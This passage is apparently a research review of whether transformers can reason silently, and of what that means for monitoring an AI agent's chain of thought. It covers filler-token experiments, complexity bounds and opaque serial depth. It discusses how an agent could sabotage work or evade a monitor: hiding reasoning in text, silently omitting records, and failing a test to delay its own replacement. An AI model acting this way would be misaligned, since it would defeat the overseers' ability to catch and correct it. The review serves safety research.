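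When the model solved the equations with dots, the steps from bec to the final answer became readable in the same order of layers as when it answered at once, but they were spread over many positions. With a chain of thought, each result appeared just before the model wrote it down. The researchers present this as a visual comparison on a single task, but it fits the view that filler gives a model more room at each layer, not more layers. It also suggests why filler can double accuracy on a sequential problem. DeepSeek V3 may have enough layers for the four steps but have trouble handling all the numbers at one or two positions.

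The researchers also tried to recover the intermediate results without knowing them in advance. For each question, they collected the words and numbers that stood out across the dots, gave the top 50 to a Claude model, and asked it to guess what the first model had been working on. Its two best guesses included the right intermediate results for 82 to 94% of the questions, depending on the task and model. The test covered only questions that the first model had answered correctly and that had an intermediate result one can name, such as a number or a city.

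### Is the filler only a cue?

An unusual prompt can also change a model's answers without adding useful computation. A line of dots might suggest a test in which accuracy matters, or make the model follow the required format more closely. Direct scores would then rise for the same reason they rise with better instructions.

Greenblatt tested Opus 4.5 on the competition problems and found that the extra tokens raised accuracy, while the prompt's description of them hardly mattered. The plain prompt scored 45.2%, and adding a sentence that announced filler tokens, without including any, gave 45.8%. Including the counted numbers without an announcement gave 50.4%. With an announcement, the score was 51.1% whether the prompt called the numbers filler or distractors.

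Filler before the question can act as a cue, but the model can't use it to work on a question it hasn't read. Baherwani and colleagues had Opus 4.5 multiply four-digit numbers with the word "pause" repeated many times before or after the question. Accuracy rose by 8.9 points with filler after the question and by only 1.6 with filler before it. On nested arithmetic, it rose by 6.7 points with filler after the question and fell by 1.6 with filler before it. Brauer and colleagues also found no gain from filler before the question. Together with the swapped activations, these results make it hard to explain the gains of Opus 4.5 or DeepSeek V3 as the effect of a cue alone.

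Qwen3-235B behaves differently. Without solved examples, adding a count as filler raised its multiplication score from 57.3% to 60.9%. Baherwani and colleagues then blocked the positions of the count from reading any earlier text, including the question, and the score was still 60.7%. The computation at those positions could not have used the question, so the gain must have come from elsewhere, perhaps from a change in how the model distributes its attention. Filler can also greatly reduce accuracy. When Qwen3.5-397B ran on the researchers' own machines, a list of animal names lowered its multiplication score from 90.6% to zero, because the model wrote long responses instead of using the short answer format.

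Some gains from repetition also look more like better prompting than extra computation. With no solved examples, Opus 4.5 scored 65% on sums of two facts, and 85% when the prompt repeated the question five times. Adding ten examples to the repeated question raised the score only to 86%, so repetition can largely replace the examples. Examples come before the question, so they can't add any computation about it. This suggests that repetition partly helps in the same way examples do, for example by making clear what kind of answer to give.

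The same doubt applies to *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025), which reports that adding spaces, full stops and other empty tokens raised scores on MMLU and ARC by up to 12 points. Smaller models tended to benefit from almost any token. But chain of thought helps little on most questions in these benchmarks, so it would be surprising if a lack of computation had lowered the models' scores that much.

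### Lower bounds on silent ability

Prompts with filler or repeated questions also count when one tests a claim of necessity, so a direct score from one plain prompt is only a lower bound on what the model can do silently. This holds whether filler works by adding computation or as a cue. The reason matters only for explaining the gap, which one can divide into two parts:

accuracy gap = (chain of thought − direct with filler) + (direct with filler − plain direct)

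On the competition problems, filler closed 6 points of Opus 4.5's 46-point gap between accuracy with and without chain of thought, leaving 40. On four-digit multiplication, the gap was at most 28 points, and using a count as filler closed 10 of them, or at least 35%. The model did not need written intermediate results for the part of each gap that filler closed.

The part that remains isn't necessarily due to missing words. Accuracy levels off as filler gets longer and often falls when there is a lot of it. We would expect this if the remaining problems need more sequential steps than the layers allow, but also if the model never learned to use so many empty positions, like the 3SUM models that stayed at 71% until their training included suitable written solutions. Baherwani and colleagues tried to teach Qwen3-235B to use filler better, both with examples and by rewarding correct answers,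 but neither method produced a lasting benefit from filler. The limit is therefore hard to move in that model, but the cause could still be either its layers or its training.

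## From task gaps to claims about hidden strategy

An AI agent that sabotaged a project without getting caught would have to plan. It would need to work out which changes do damage, who reviews them and how to make each one look innocent. Korbak and colleagues argue that models built on today's transformers can't do that much planning silently, which gives a monitor that reads the chain of thought a good chance of catching it. The argument runs roughly as follows:

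1. The most harmful strategies take many steps of reasoning, each dependent on earlier ones.
2. Models can't carry out that many dependent steps silently.
3. A model that pursues such a strategy must therefore write some of the steps down.
4. A person or another model can read those steps and recognise the harm.

Accuracy gaps are evidence only about how many steps a model can take silently, not about whether the most serious harms need difficult reasoning. Korbak and colleagues leave that question open, though they think such reasoning is probably needed for sabotage and for self-exfiltration, in which a model copies itself out of its developer's control.

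### What one forward pass can't compute

Complexity theory, which sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them, gives some formal support to the claim about silent steps. In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved that transformers with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can solve only problems in TC⁰ without written steps. The same class limits what filler tokens can add. A transformer processes all the tokens in a layer at once, which makes it fast to train on large amounts of text but limits it to one round of computation per layer.

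If standard conjectures hold, solving systems of linear equations, some forms of planning, and the general problem of deciding whether a logical formula can be true all lie outside TC⁰. For linear equations, the conjecture is that TC⁰ is smaller than P, the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in time polynomial in the length of the input. Most complexity theorists believe this, but nobody has proved it.

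A more concrete example is tracking an object as it turns. Suppose the object has 60 possible orientations, and the input is a list of *n* rotations to apply in order. Counting how often each rotation occurs isn't enough, because turning left and then tipping forward gives a different result from tipping forward first. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses this problem because its theoretical limit is unusually severe. Again under a standard conjecture, a circuit of fixed depth can do no better than guess the final orientation once the list is long enough. This is stronger than Merrill and Sabharwal's result, which rules out perfect solutions but not a model that fails only on rare inputs.

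He and colleagues trained small transformers to write down the orientation after every rotation. These networks were always right, even on lists of 128 rotations. When the researchers replaced the written steps with filler, random tokens or a fixed template, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the same as guessing (1.7%). Other networks had to answer silently, although they were trained with the correct orientation after each rotation. With two layers they could follow about 8 rotations, with four layers about 30, and with eight layers about 110.

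How far written steps lift the limit depends on how many there are. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), Merrill and Sabharwal worked this out for an input of length *n*:

| Written steps | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log *n* | At most problems that need very little memory |
| About *n* | Any process with a fixed number of states, such as the turning object |
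| Any polynomial in *n* | Exactly the problems in P |

The overview *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) cites later proofs that an ordinary transformer with about log *n* chain-of-thought steps stays inside TC⁰. In theory, therefore, a very short chain of thought adds almost nothing on long inputs. The positive results in the table assume slightly idealised transformers, and show that suitable weights exist but not that training would find them.

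### Opaque serial depth

These theorems describe what happens as inputs grow without limit. Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead calculate a number for a particular model, which they call its opaque serial depth. They break the network into simple operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers or applying a smooth function to one. The depth is the number of operations on the longest path through the network.

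A tiny network with one input, two layers of four units and one output has a depth of nine. Each unit in the first layer multiplies the input by a weight and applies a function, so that layer has a depth of two. Each unit in the second layer multiplies four numbers by weights, adds the products and applies a function. The multiplications can happen at the same time, so they count as one step. The additions take two steps, because the network can add two pairs at once and then add the two sums. Applying the function takes one more, which gives the second layer a depth of four. The output unit also multiplies and adds but applies no function, so its depth is three.

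Opaque serial depth is the longest such path between two points that people can read. In an ordinary transformer, each written token is a readable point, so the count starts again with every token. For Gemma 3 27B, Google's largest model in that family, the upper bound is

depth = 11,322 + 20 × log₂ *T*

where *T* is the number of tokens in the text. At the model's maximum of 131,072 tokens, this gives 11,662. Doubling the text adds only 20 operations.

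The count depends heavily on the architecture. In some experimental designs, the model feeds its final activations back into its first layer instead of turning them into a token. If people can't read those activations, each step adds the depth of a full forward pass. Gemma 3 27B would reach a depth of almost 12 million after 1,000 of these steps. A memory that stores activations from one conversation to the next would remove the bound. The claim that models can't take many steps silently is therefore about current designs, and a developer can make it false by choosing a different one.

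A model's size affects the bound less than its number of layers does. Brown-Cohen and colleagues wrote a program that calculates the bound automatically, though the result is looser than one worked out by hand. The program gave 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B but only 4,096 for a model with 91 billion parameters, about 11 billion of which are active for any one token. The larger model has only 28 layers, which probably accounts for much of the difference.

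Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, propose a version that companies could report for their models before training them. For a standard transformer, their count is roughly

layers × (4 × log₂ *D* + log₂ *T* + 17)

where *D* is the length of each list of activations and both logarithms are rounded up. A model with 64 layers, lists of 5,120 numbers and a text of 32,768 tokens has a depth of 64 × (52 + 15 + 17) = 5,376. They define a single operation differently from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, so the two sets of figures aren't comparable. Redwood Research, the AI safety organisation where they work, reports that no open model that reasons in text exceeds 17,000 on this measure and that the figure has grown slowly. A looped transformer, which runs the same layers several times for each token, multiplies its depth by the number of loops.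 Doubling the depth this way would equal years of growth in ordinary models.

### Why the bounds are loose

A depth of 11,662 operations doesn't mean that a model can reason through 11,662 steps, because looking up a single fact may take several layers and so hundreds or thousands of operations. To use the bound to show that a harmful strategy needs written reasoning, someone would have to prove that the strategy takes more operations than the bound allows. Nobody seems to have done this for any realistic example.

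The theorems are loose for a different reason. Merrill and Sabharwal warned in 2022 that a transformer might easily solve these hard problems when the input is short. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025), they calculated how short the input must be. The turning object shows why a few layers can handle many steps. A network can combine eight rotations in pairs to get four, combine those to get two, and then combine the last two. That takes three rounds, compared with seven if it combined them one at a time, and 128 rotations would take only seven rounds.

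Merrill and Sabharwal show that a transformer with 32 layers can follow such a process for up to 107 symbols, or decide whether two nodes are connected in a graph with up to 128 nodes. With 80 layers, the limits rise to 440,000 symbols and 2.1 billion nodes. The largest models would therefore face no practical limit on these problems if training produced the right weights.

Training often doesn't find them. He and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B the rotation problem in words, along with the effect of each rotation on every orientation. With four rotations, the model was right 62% of the time when it reasoned in writing, but never more than 3% of the time with filler or no reasoning. A small network with four layers could follow about 30 rotations silently, so a lack of layers can't be why Qwen failed at four rotations. Qwen also did no better when the order of the rotations didn't matter, a version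 that needs little more than counting. He and colleagues present these results as agreeing with their theory. They do agree, but the results would look the same if Qwen had never learned to do such problems silently.

The paper's mathematics tests have the same weakness. Four open models lost 52 to 60 points on MATH-500 when the researchers replaced their finished chains of thought with filler. He and colleagues interpret the remaining accuracy of 13 to 33% as the share of the benchmark the models can solve without sequential computation. But nobody knows the theoretical limit for these problems, and the researchers used one method to force a direct answer. A better prompt might raise the score, as with Greenblatt's first run on competition problems.

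The measured failures therefore occur far below the proven limits. They support the argument less than they first appear to, because a failure of learning can disappear in the next model even if the number of layers stays the same.

### How many steps a strategy needs

Trivia questions and star graphs also differ from strategic reasoning in ways that could matter. To answer a chain of trivia questions, the model has to retrieve obscure facts from memory, whereas an agent planning sabotage would have most of the relevant facts in its context, such as the code, its instructions and the reviewer's name. When Greenblatt put the facts in the prompt, Claude Opus 4.5 silently completed most chains of four lookups, far more than it could from memory.

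Star graphs also put everything in the prompt. GPT-5.4 beat guessing on them up to seven steps ahead, but was reliable only up to about four or five. These results are probably a better guide to planning with visible facts than the trivia results, but they may still underestimate how far ahead a model can plan, because star graphs deliberately leave out the clues to the right branch that are plentiful in a real project. For example, an agent looking for passwords doesn't have to search every path if one file has "credentials" in its name.

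Some harmful strategies are also very short. Suppose a developer tells an agent that a new model will replace it as soon as the new model passes a set of tests. The agent only has to infer that a failed test would delay its replacement, and then make one fail. Korbak and colleagues accept that some dangerous actions take little reasoning, and they expect such actions to become more common as people trust AI systems with more important work. Baherwani and colleagues found that Opus 4.5 can use filler tokens to pursue a simple hidden goal alongside its main task. This provides little evidence about elaborate plots, but it shows that some hidden goals need not appear in the text.

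A long strategy can also consist of short decisions. After each action, an agent sees the changed files or the reply to its message and can use them to choose its next action. Its actions serve as a working record, as the moves already written do in a Blocksworld plan. An agent that makes a small damaging change whenever it can doesn't need to hold a long plan in its activations.

Defenders of monitoring reasonably reply that a monitor can read the agent's actions as well. Avoiding detection also adds steps, because the agent has to predict what the reviewer will check and adjust its behaviour. The experiments on arithmetic, facts and graphs don't measure how many steps this adds.

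### Steps that training moves inside

Training can reduce the number of steps a model has to write. A small network learned to multiply silently as its written steps were gradually removed during training. He and colleagues point out that their theorem still applies to such networks, since a model that answers in one pass is a shallow circuit however it learned the task. But the theorem applies only when the input is long enough, and a ten-step strategy may well be too short.

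A model might also follow a harmful strategy out of habit, much as a chess player can play a memorised opening without working out why each move is good, because other players did that work long ago. If training has repeatedly rewarded a model for hiding failed tests, the model may hide them in a familiar situation without first reasoning that this will earn a reward. The strategy developed over many training updates, and neither the number of layers nor opaque serial depth limits what a model can learn across updates.

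Xu and colleagues found that models trained only on the final answers to six-step star-graph problems never learned to solve them silently. They argue that if similar limits hold more broadly, models may need to be taught a strategy with several coordinated steps explicitly or else write it out, which lends some support to monitoring their chain of thought.

Their result makes it less likely that rewarding only outcomes would produce a long silent strategy all at once. But ordinary training includes easy cases as well as hard ones, and small networks trained on such a mixture learned to search much further ahead. A silent strategy could develop the same way, starting as a simple trick and becoming more elaborate.

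Habits fit only the situations in which the model learned them. If the reviewer changes or a new security check appears, the model has to work out something new, and it may need to write out its reasoning to do so. Monitoring should therefore be better at catching improvised harm than practised harm. That is still useful, but it is narrower than the argument's original claim.

### Needing to write and writing legibly

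A model that must write its reasoning down doesn't have to write it in a form that people understand. The theorems require only that the text carry the intermediate results to the next forward pass, so a model could use ordinary words with private meanings. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that transformers can, in principle, hide a computation in text in a way nobody could detect, and they expect that training a model to do this would eventually work.

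*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) describes two ways monitoring could fail even for tasks that need a chain of thought. The model might reason without words, for instance by passing activations from step to step, or it might encode its reasoning within the text. The roadmap doesn't require the chain of thought to be a complete or faithful account of how the model reached its answer. The text can include irrelevant passages as long as the reasoning that matters for the dangerous task is present and readable.

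But even a perfectly readable chain of thought could omit the relevant part. An agent moving a company's records to a new database may need hundreds of written steps to do the job, but only one silent inference to decide which record to leave out. Because its silent computation is limited, it has to write out its reasoning about the move, but it can decide on the omission without writing anything about it. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that a chain of thought might contain only benign-looking reasoning while the incriminating part stays hidden.

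They expect current models to write legibly because pretraining on human text gives them a strong tendency to use words as people do. That tendency comes from training, so further training can weaken it. One risk is reinforcement learning that rewards only correct results, because nothing in it specifically favors readable reasoning. Measures of depth can't detect such a change. Sheffield and colleagues deliberately count ordinary text as a readable point even if later training has made it illegible, and they recommend using their measure alongside tests of monitorability. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought was substantially harder to monitor than those of earlier models, according to the model card quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

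### Testing the argument directly

Emmons and colleagues tested the argument more directly in 2025. They gave Google's Gemini models difficult science questions with hints that pointed to a wrong answer. Simple hints stated that answer in the text around the question, while complex hints gave a rule the model had to use to calculate it. If the argument is right, models should be able to follow simple hints secretly but not complex ones.

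Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, repeated the test on eleven models from six families and found broadly the same pattern. All eleven followed simple hints more often than they would have picked those answers by chance, and many didn't mention the hint. The effect was largest in GPT-5.5, which secretly followed simple hints 38 points more often than it chose the same answers with no hint. With complex hints, the difference fell to 5 points for GPT-5.5 and was close to zero for most other models, though Qwen3.5-122B still had a 17-point difference on a different kind of complex hint.

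The pattern fits the argument, but it has another possible explanation. A model might ignore a complex hint because it can't work the hint out silently, or because reasoning openly about the hint makes the model less likely to follow it. Dhoot and colleagues say that their experiment can't separate the two explanations.

Their second experiment suggests that something other than necessity keeps the reasoning visible. They used five kinds of complex hint, including multiplication and logic puzzles, and measured how much more accurately each model decoded them with chain of thought than without. They call this gap "CoT-necessity", although the gap alone doesn't establish necessity. It didn't correlate with how often the model followed a hint without mentioning it. Even when a model could decode the hints silently, it followed them without saying so at most 30% of the time.

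This is encouraging for monitoring today, but nobody had told these models to conceal anything. Dhoot and colleagues also warn that training against a monitor could stop models from thinking out loud in this way. They checked only whether a model wrote about a hint and did not test whether a monitor could understand what it wrote.

The gaps differed a lot between models. On multi-digit multiplication, Claude Opus 4.8 gained at most 12 points from a chain of thought, while GPT-5.5 gained 44 to 56. GPT-5.5's large gap is hard to reconcile with its direct score of 98.5% on four-digit multiplication in Baherwani and colleagues' test. The numbers may have been longer here, or the earlier test may have failed to prevent some hidden reasoning. Either way, a developer can't assume that its model needs a chain of thought for a task because another company's model does, and Dhoot and colleagues conclude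 that each model needs its own tests.

Following a hint is also very different from carrying out a strategy. Balesni and colleagues once inferred from models' failures on two-hop questions that agents might be easier to oversee, but they now suggest that researchers may have to move beyond such questions. They recommend giving agents realistic tasks, having another model monitor their chains of thought, and checking whether the monitor catches misbehaviour.

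Running the same tasks with written reasoning switched off would show which part of the argument fails. If an agent could sabotage a project just as well without a chain of thought, it wouldn't need one for that sabotage. If it succeeded only with a chain of thought and the monitor still missed the sabotage, either the text revealed too little or the monitor failed to understand it. The test would also have to limit the notes and comments an agent can leave in its files, because the agent could otherwise write out its reasoning there.
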